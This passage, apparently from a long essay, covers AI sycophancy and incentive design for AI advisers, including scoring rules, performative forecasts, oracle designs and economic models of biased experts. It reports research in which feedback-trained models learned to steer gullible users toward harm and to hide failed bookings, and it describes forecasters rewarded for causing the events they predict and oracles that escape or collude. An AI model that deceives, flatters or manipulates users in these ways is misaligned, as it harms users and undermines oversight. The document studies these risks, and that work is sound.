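Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model with "different goals" from the ones it wanted. The published facts are equally consistent with a habit of flattery, because rewarding agreeable answers more highly makes them more common whether or not the model takes the user's rating into account when it writes. One could test this by checking whether the model flattered users less when told that nobody would rate the answer, but OpenAI reported no such test.

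The model's instructions may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI first changed those instructions to reduce the harm quickly while it prepared the full withdrawal.

### Where the tendency to agree comes from

User ratings cannot fully explain sycophancy, because models already tend to give way to users before any training on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several families of models. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, often abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user. In every family, the finished model sided with the user more than the base model did on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The largest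 increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

This is evidence that much of the sycophancy in current models is a habit. A model trained to imitate examples gets no reward for pleasing anyone, but it learns to write validating replies if the examples contain them. But later training stages can strengthen the habit. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which preference data rewarded sycophantic answers, and a formal analysis of how optimisation can amplify such biases.

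It also describes a test of 11 models on moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever party was asking. An impartial adviser would give both parties the same verdict. But the two parties also tell the story differently, so the result could reflect a habit of agreeing with the narrator rather than a wish to please.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also summarises a similarly ambiguous finding by Kim and Khashabi. They found that an objection sways a model more when it arrives as the next message in a conversation than when the model compares the two arguments side by side. A model that wanted approval might behave this way, because only the conversation contains somebody to please, but a model that had seen many conversations in which one speaker politely gives in might do the same.

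### Models that learned which users to mislead

Some models treat users differently depending on how those users are likely to respond. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They collected conversations, used the ratings to adjust the model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training before the experiment and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

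| Situation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Supporting the wish | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
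| A user asks about politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. It gave different advice on nearly identical accounts of the same problem, depending on how the user's character was described.

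This comes close to the earlier test of varying an answer's effects while the correct answer stays the same. Heroin is as dangerous for a gullible user as for anyone else, but the user's gullibility affects which answer earns a thumbs-up. Still, the model may only have learned to give certain responses to certain descriptions. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting appeared even when the notes did not call anyone gullible. Any cue that separated the two groups was enough, as one would expect if training had attached a different response to each cue. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could keep the description of a gullible user but tell the model that this user gives low ratings for encouragement. A model that steers towards ratings would then give better advice, and one that responds to the cue would not.

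The booking experiment shows a change of method more clearly. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead it learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Such a switch is a sign of agency under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but here it happened over further rounds of training. The training process produced a new way of getting good ratings, while each version of the assistant may simply have repeated what had worked.

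When Williams and colleagues let the models reason in writing before answering, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being, and sometimes also expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and note that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it does not settle the question either. The learned behaviour often carried over to settings the models had not been trained in, which is some evidence of a tendency broader than a response to one kind of cue.

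A client or regulator could easily miss targeting of this kind. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples during training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. These were simulations, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking-type setting was unrealistic. They also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and the harm did not increase much.

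Whether training on approval teaches a model to target individual users probably depends on what the model can see about the people judging it. A model usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can learn only what works on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines training on the satisfaction of users, some of whom are at fault in the situations they describe. It tests whether the model becomes more willing to endorse everyone or changes how well it distinguishes users who are at fault from those who are not. The title suggests that the model lowers its standard for everyone, which would not require targeting any particular user.

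### Whether clients prefer flattery, and what it does to them

Drexler's prediction about competition depends on what clients choose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

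They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

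These experiments show how flattery affects people, but not why models flatter. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they produced both versions by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified or unjustified, so the sycophancy came from the instructions. The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, and included no neutral adviser or group that received no advice.

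Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice, and their results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument supporting the participant's leaning than one opposing it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

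The likely explanation is that even a one-sided chatbot told people things they had not considered. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap between supporting and opposing arguments grew to 59 points and most of the benefit disappeared, although choices ended up no further apart than without advice. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

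The two sets of results are compatible. People may prefer approval to disapproval, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and still dislike being flattered more than current models already flatter them. The subject probably matters too, because a personal quarrel, unlike most investment decisions, involves a person's self-image. If so, competition would push advisers towards a level of flattery that people like, which would be higher for personal advice.

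Clients' confidence in advice is also a poor guide to its quality. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples which fit the user's theory instead of examples typical of the world. Suppose someone thinks a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it allows any number. An assistant that offers 4, 8 and 12 has said nothing false, but each example makes the user surer of the wrong rule. Numbers drawn at random from those the rule allows would have exposed the mistake. In an experiment on discovering such rules, participants who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. An assistant could choose examples this way simply because it tends to build on what the user has said.

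Feedback from real use also suggests that ratings can reward harmful advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they would regret received more thumbs-up ratings than average, though this may be because some people want to defer to an adviser. A scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored responses with this potential above alternatives, so replacing users with an automated judge may not remove the problem.

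Return visits would be a similarly unreliable score. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people. An owner who trained an adviser on return visits would reward it for this dependence, even if the adviser had only a habit of agreeing.

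## How rewarding accurate forecasts can reward influence over events

An owner who distrusts clients' ratings could reward an adviser for accurate forecasts instead. The owner can check each forecast against what happens, so the reward doesn't require any client to like the forecast or follow it. This works well when the forecast cannot affect the event, as with tomorrow's weather. When the forecast can affect the event, the same reward may favour forecasts that make events easier to predict.

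### Why honesty pays when a forecast changes nothing

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that paying an expert $5 for any forecast is proper, though it gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

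Some natural formulas are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and receives a penalty equal to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Squaring the gap solves this. If the event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected squared error is

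*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when the forecast is honest and positive otherwise. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster cannot change *q*, so the only way to minimize the expected error is to report *q*.

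Another strictly proper rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Language models learn to predict text under this rule.

Both rules work only if the forecast does not change *q*. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and McCarthy stated it explicitly in a 1956 paper.

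### A forecast that causes a bank run

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Suppose many depositors follow an AI system's forecasts. If the system announces a 10% chance of a run, few people react and the chance is 10%. If it announces 99%, enough people panic to make the chance 99%. The system could honestly give either forecast, because each matches the probability it produces.

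However, the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. A reward for accuracy alone therefore favours the forecast that causes the run, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one.

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and change what it describes. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that a forecast can allow for this reaction and still be accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that some forecast will match the outcome it causes if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, without sudden jumps.

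Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and release it, which changes the data it is used on next. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020, and their distinction between stable and optimal forecasts applies to the bank example. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes it produced. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. The forecasts of 10% and 99% are both stable, but 99% scores better once we count its effect on depositors.

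Perdomo later proved, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), that developers can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect events. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. But calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. In an extreme case where every event's chance equals its forecast, a system could forecast 50% for everything and be perfectly calibrated, yet have the largest expected error possible for an honest forecast. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would also come true, with no error.

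### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

The forecaster in the bank example was honest. But *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally misstates what the forecaster believes.

Even a small influence over events can make an inaccurate forecast score better than an accurate one. Suppose a forecast of 35% would match the real chance exactly, and each 10-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by 2 points in the same direction. A forecast of 30% lowers the real chance to 34%, so it is wrong by 4 points, which adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected squared error. But an event with a 34% chance is slightly less uncertain than one with a 35% chance, which lowers the expected error by 0.0031, so the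 forecaster scores better by understating the risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues also use the example of a bank run, where depositors react to the forecast. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) match the resulting chance of a run, but none of them has the lowest expected error.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected squared error |
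|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best score goes to a forecaster that announces a certain run, which is both false and harmful.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring probabilities were, on average, a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted from the forecast, though these were toy models with simple effects.

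Choosing a different scoring rule helps only in limited cases. If there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, some rules can keep the misstatement as small as the owner likes. But those rules reward accuracy far more near some probabilities than near others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small.

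### When the advice decides which outcome anyone sees

Some forecasts cannot come true. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. The solution is to ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy.

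Clients often need conditional forecasts. For example, a patient choosing a treatment wants to know what each one would do. But only the chosen treatment produces an outcome to score. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring forecasts this way can reward an expert for misleading the person who has to decide.

The figures in Boeken and colleagues' version of the example could describe two drugs, A, which cures 50% of patients, and B, which cures 25%. A doctor always prescribes the drug with the higher forecast. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the doctor prescribes drug A and the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser claims that drug A cures only 20%, the doctor prescribes drug B and the expected error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The adviser gets a better score even though half as many patients recover, and the false forecast is never exposed because nobody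 takes drug A.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when several experts forecast in turn and each gets a score for improving on the last forecast. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The final expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will score nothing for leaving the wind forecast unchanged. By claiming that wind has no chance, the expert can make the company invest in solar and expect to score 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

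Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy that gives every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the doctor gives 95% of patients the drug that looks better and 5% the other one. The owner then divides each score by the probability of the choice that led to it, so a score for the rarer choice is multiplied by 20. On average, both forecasts count equally whichever drug the doctor favours, and the adviser gains nothing by changing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

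Under this remedy, 5% of patients receive the drug that the doctor thinks is worse. Doctors can justify that in a clinical trial when they do not know which drug is better, but it is harder to defend once they have good evidence. Chen and colleagues proved that a market of experts cannot have these incentives unless the choice is partly random, and that the same is true of a single expert in nearly all cases.

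A client who wants the best average result can avoid choosing at random by asking only for a recommendation and paying the expert according to how good the outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, studied which payments also make the expert honest about the likely outcome of the recommended action. One solution, from Boeken and colleagues, is to add a small reward for accuracy to a larger reward for results.

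With the two drugs, the owner could set the adviser's reward at 1 for each cure plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for an honest adviser and 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125 for one that steers the doctor to drug B. Accuracy adds at most 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 lost by recommending the worse drug. The owner has to know the smallest possible difference between two options' cure rates to set the weight.

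These payments assume that the client follows the recommendation. If the client may refuse it, paying for results again rewards persuasion, the problem Drexler described. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) avoids this by scoring a recommendation against an outside fact, whether or not the client follows the advice. For example, a later biopsy might show which disease a patient had, and the owner could score the recommended treatment by its value against that disease. The method fails if the client always follows the advice and the only evidence is how the chosen treatment turned out.

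Another assumption is that the adviser can gain only its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have their own interest in the decision.

### When training rewards influence

These results are about which forecasts would score best. Whether a trained adviser learns to give those forecasts depends on whether its answers affected the outcomes it was trained on.

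Suppose developers train a system on records of banks from past decades. If the system predicts a 99% chance of a run on a bank that survived, its answer cannot make depositors panic years earlier. The training algorithm treats the answer as a large error and adjusts the system to reduce it. Training on a fixed data set therefore does not reward influence, even if the finished system's forecasts later cause runs.

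A system that learns from events that follow its own answers can be rewarded for influencing those events. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that could improve their scores by changing the data they would receive next. It distinguishes between whether an incentive exists and whether the training method can detect it. An algorithm that uses only the error on the current forecast may never detect that the forecast made later ones easier.

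In their simplest test, the researchers asked a system to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the surviving systems often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other more predictable.

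The predictor in this test consisted of only two stored numbers, so it could not have represented a plan or a goal. It came to influence events because the selection process kept whichever copies had happened to make their own future easier to predict. An owner who releases several versions of an adviser and keeps the one with the best record could select for influence in the same way, even if each version was trained on a fixed data set.

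Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which articles users would click on. Showing an article increased interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Replacing weak copies of the predictor with strong ones made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually ended up being a single type of user. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it shows that selection can strengthen them, but not how large they are on real news sites.

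In the simple tests, moving each copy between separate environments nearly eliminated the problem, because another copy then benefited from any change it had made. This did not work well in the news simulation. The problem can also arise without selection between copies. In three of five runs of another test, a standard learning algorithm set to maximize only immediate reward still learned to give up reward now for more at the next step.

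Rewarding a system for long-run accuracy can give it an incentive to influence events. Suppose that a misleading forecast today would change the chances of 100 later events from 50% to 80%. The expected squared error on each would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, a total reduction of 9, while the misleading forecast would add at most 1. A system scored on each forecast separately would have no reason to accept a larger error today for smaller ones later, but one that had learned to maximise its total accuracy would. It would therefore have a reason to make the world more predictable and to protect whatever influence allowed it to do so.

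### Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles, including a counterfactual oracle, to remove the reward for influence. They made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent, maximises its reward, and could escape its confinement by giving a certain answer.

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit in three months.
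2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random device decides, with a small probability such as 1%, to hide the answer permanently.
4. If the device hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
5. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing what people do. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. If the bank has a 10% chance of a run without an announcement, the oracle should forecast 10%. A forecast of 99% would cause a run only if people read it, and in that case the oracle would earn no reward.

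The main drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody received it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 if the forecast had stayed hidden made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

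The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If 1% of answers were hidden, it would learn from only about one question in 100, and people would have to do without its answer to that question. They could not ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The question also needs an outcome that the automatic system can measure without being open to manipulation. Testing whether a treatment works, for instance, requires someone to give the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

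### Limiting the oracle to a few safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. The owner lists answers that seem safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. The oracle chooses one, people act on it, and the owner rewards the oracle according to what happens. If the question is which of 11 shares will do best next week, the reward could run from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

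This design can handle questions with no obvious right answer. For example, to find the most promising research project, a funder could support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If asked whether there will be a bank run, the oracle could cause one by answering "yes". If asked which share will rise, it could push up a share's price by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. This rules out many of the questions on which an influential adviser would be most useful.

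The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The same problem limits how much information people can safely obtain. Five binary digits can distinguish 32 answers and ten can distinguish 1,024, so an owner might ask two oracles for five digits each. If the owner can't check and reward the first five digits before asking for the rest, the two oracles could together send a message that neither could have sent alone.

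Both designs work by controlling the reward, so neither would necessarily restrain an oracle whose learned goal is something else.

### Later alternatives

More recent proposals are meant to keep the published forecast useful while removing the reward for making events predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty term *q*(1 − *q*) from the outcomes and subtracting it from the squared error. This leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero for both the 10% and the 99% forecast of a bank run. The change removes the adviser's reason to prefer the run but doesn't give it a reason to avoid one. The estimate also requires repeated outcomes, so the method is better suited to an adviser that makes the same forecast about many similar patients than to one that makes a single forecast about a national bank.

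*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes two or more forecasters compete, so that whatever one gains, the others lose. Making an event easier to predict helps every forecaster equally, so it doesn't improve anyone's score.

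In the two-drug example, the doctor would use the more favourable of two advisers' forecasts for each drug. If one adviser understated drug A, the other could honestly report 50%, the doctor would prescribe drug A, and the honest adviser would win. This arrangement works only if the rival knows enough to expose the false forecast. It also gives an adviser no positive reason to be accurate about a drug the doctor does not prescribe.

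Owners can also keep the scoring rule and change how the system learns. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting the forecast to fit a fixed set of observed outcomes, then publishing the new forecast, collecting new outcomes and repeating. Under suitable conditions, this process leads to honest forecasts without rewarding the system for choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another. The Scientist AI proposal, which uses a fixed training objective, also aims to avoid rewarding the system for its forecasts' effects.

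The forecast the system settles on depends on its first forecast. Under the formula for the bank run, a first forecast below 60% leads over repeated rounds to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. A first forecast that happens to be above 60% could therefore lead the system to keep forecasting a run, and probably cause the run itself, even if the system has no goal of causing one.

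## Why human experts' interests diverge from their clients', and which causes an AI system shares

Scoring rules are easiest to design when an adviser has nothing to gain except the score. Human experts also want to earn an income and protect their reputation, and either interest can lead them to give advice that doesn't meet the client's needs. An AI system earns no salary, but its training or its owner may give it similar interests. Whether it gives better advice than a human expert depends on whether that happens and on which interests cause bad advice.

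### The principal–agent problem

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, whether or not the agent chooses outputs for their effects. A principal–agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) counts both the harm the agent does and the expense of supervising it as costs of this problem.

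Clients are at serious risk only when an expert's interests differ from theirs and they can't fully check the expert's advice. If a doctor wants exactly what the patient wants, it is safe for the doctor to know far more than the patient. Even a greedy doctor can do little harm to a patient who can check everything.

The difference in knowledge takes two forms. One is hidden action, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates with a miner whose employer cannot see how hard the miner works. A search that finds gold is worth $2,000 and one that doesn't is worth $500. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds, but a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives the miner a reason, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about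 $1,433 after paying the bonus.

With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal needs to know, as the seller of a used car knows its faults. Advice mostly involves this second form, which is harder to design a bonus for. The mine owner can see whether there is gold, but a patient who agrees to an unnecessary filling ends up with a tooth that doesn't hurt, and it wouldn't have hurt without the filling either. Economists call such a service a credence good because the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed.

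### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a client can learn from an adviser with different interests. In the standard numerical example of their model, the adviser could be a dentist.

A patient needs an amount of treatment θ, between 0 (none) and 1 (the most any patient needs), and every amount is equally likely. The dentist sees θ and sends a message, and the patient then chooses an amount *a*. The patient's loss is (*a* − θ)². The dentist's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so the dentist always prefers *b* more treatment than the patient needs. The patient knows *b* but cannot check the message.

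Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the patient believed exact reports, the dentist would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. A patient who expected this would subtract 0.1, which would give the dentist a reason to add 0.2, so the patient could not keep relying on exact figures.

A rougher message can. Suppose the dentist says only whether the need is above or below some cut-off *t*. The patient responds with the middle of the range, which is *t*/2 after "below" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "above". For both messages to be believable, a dentist who sees a need of exactly *t* must be indifferent between them, so the dentist's preferred amount must lie halfway between the two responses:

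*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the patient chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. A dentist who sees a need of 0.25 wants the patient to have 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the dentist truthfully says "below 0.3".

To see whether a third message could survive, one can use a result that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives from the same indifference condition. Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one before it. With *b* = 0.1, the second range would be 0.4 longer than the first and the third 0.8 longer, and these additions alone come to more than the whole scale. For *N* messages the additions come to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which has to be less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the resulting limits: two messages require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four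 a bias below 1/24. At 0.25 or more the patient learns nothing useful and chooses 0.5 whatever the dentist says. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

The bias hurts the dentist as well as the patient. The patient's expected loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. The dentist's expected loss is always higher by *b*², or 0.01. If the dentist could guarantee exact, honest reports, the patient's loss would fall from 0.031 to zero and the dentist's from 0.041 to 0.01, but the dentist has no way to make that promise believable.

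How much a bias damages advice also depends on the question. If treatment came in only four amounts (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), a dentist with a bias of 0.1 could be completely honest, because overstating by one step would miss the dentist's preferred amount by 0.15, while the truth misses it by only 0.1. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants a buyer to purchase either of two goods and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. So an adviser paid the same for every product can still give useful advice about which one to buy, but not about whether to buy at all.

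All of this assumes an adviser who chooses messages with the client's reaction in mind. Suppose instead that a dental AI system learned from records that overstate the need for treatment, so its estimate is always 0.1 too high, however patients respond to it. A patient who knows this can subtract 0.1 and get the true figure. A system that aimed for more treatment would raise its estimate further once it learned that patients were subtracting 0.1. The two systems might overstate by the same amount at first, but only the bias without a goal has a simple correction. Patients who don't know about the bias get too much treatment either way.

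### Checking experts against what they do for themselves

An estate agent's commission gives the agent only a small part of any increase in a house's price. If the commission is 1.5%, holding out for another $10,000 brings the agent $150, which may not cover the extra weeks of work, while the owner keeps most of the rest. The agent therefore has an incentive to persuade clients to accept an early offer.

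Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, tested this by comparing sales of clients' homes with sales of estate agents' own homes. After adjusting for recorded differences between the homes, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, the price difference is about $11,000. Agents' homes may be better in ways the records miss, but that would not obviously make them slower to sell. The comparison shows what agents do when they bear the full consequences. If they believed a quick sale was best, they would presumably sell their own homes quickly too.

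Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dental practices in Switzerland. Dentists recommended treatment in more than a quarter of the visits, and those with spare capacity did so more often. The patient's teeth were the same at every visit, but dentists with empty appointments had more to gain from filling them. The experiment therefore resembles the test of changing an answer's effects while keeping the correct answer the same. However, the researchers could not assign dentists to be busy or idle, and dentists with few patients may also be less skilled.

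Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to show financial advisers different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that earns advisers money, such as chasing recent gains. Others went against the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of very cheap index funds, which follow the market. The researchers hired actors for 300 appointments in the Boston area, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research 'Sting'* (2012). The advisers often encouraged the profitable mistakes, and they recommended expensive actively managed funds even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Many of those visited appear to have been salespeople with little training in advice, which limits what the study shows about qualified advisers, but clients visiting the same offices would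 have met the same people.

The audit cannot show whether the advisers believed what they said. A Canadian study suggests that many advisers do believe their own advice, because they follow it themselves. It used data from three large financial institutions to compare advisers' own portfolios with their clients'. According to Wealthfront, a company that sells automated investing, the study found that both groups had nearly 99% of their money in actively managed funds, with average fees close to five times those of an index fund.

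Comparing what experts choose for clients with what they choose for themselves therefore suggests that estate agents act out of self-interest and that the Canadian advisers acted on mistaken beliefs. Mistaken belief is not the only cause in finance, however. Christoffersen, Evans and Musto found that brokers were more likely to sell funds that earned them higher commissions.

An AI adviser has no house to sell and no savings to invest, so nobody can compare its advice with what it does for itself. The nearest substitute is to change the effects an answer would have and see whether the AI answers differently.

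### Which causes carry over

The table compares seven common reasons why a human expert's advice departs from the client's interests.

| Cause | Effect on a human expert | Position of an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | A commission makes some recommendations more profitable | Lacks it, but a training score can play a similar part |
| Effort | Careful work is tiring, so the expert cuts corners | Has a counterpart if training penalises long answers or computing time |
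| Career | Conventional advice is safer for someone who wants promotion | Lacks it, but owners keep some versions and discard others |
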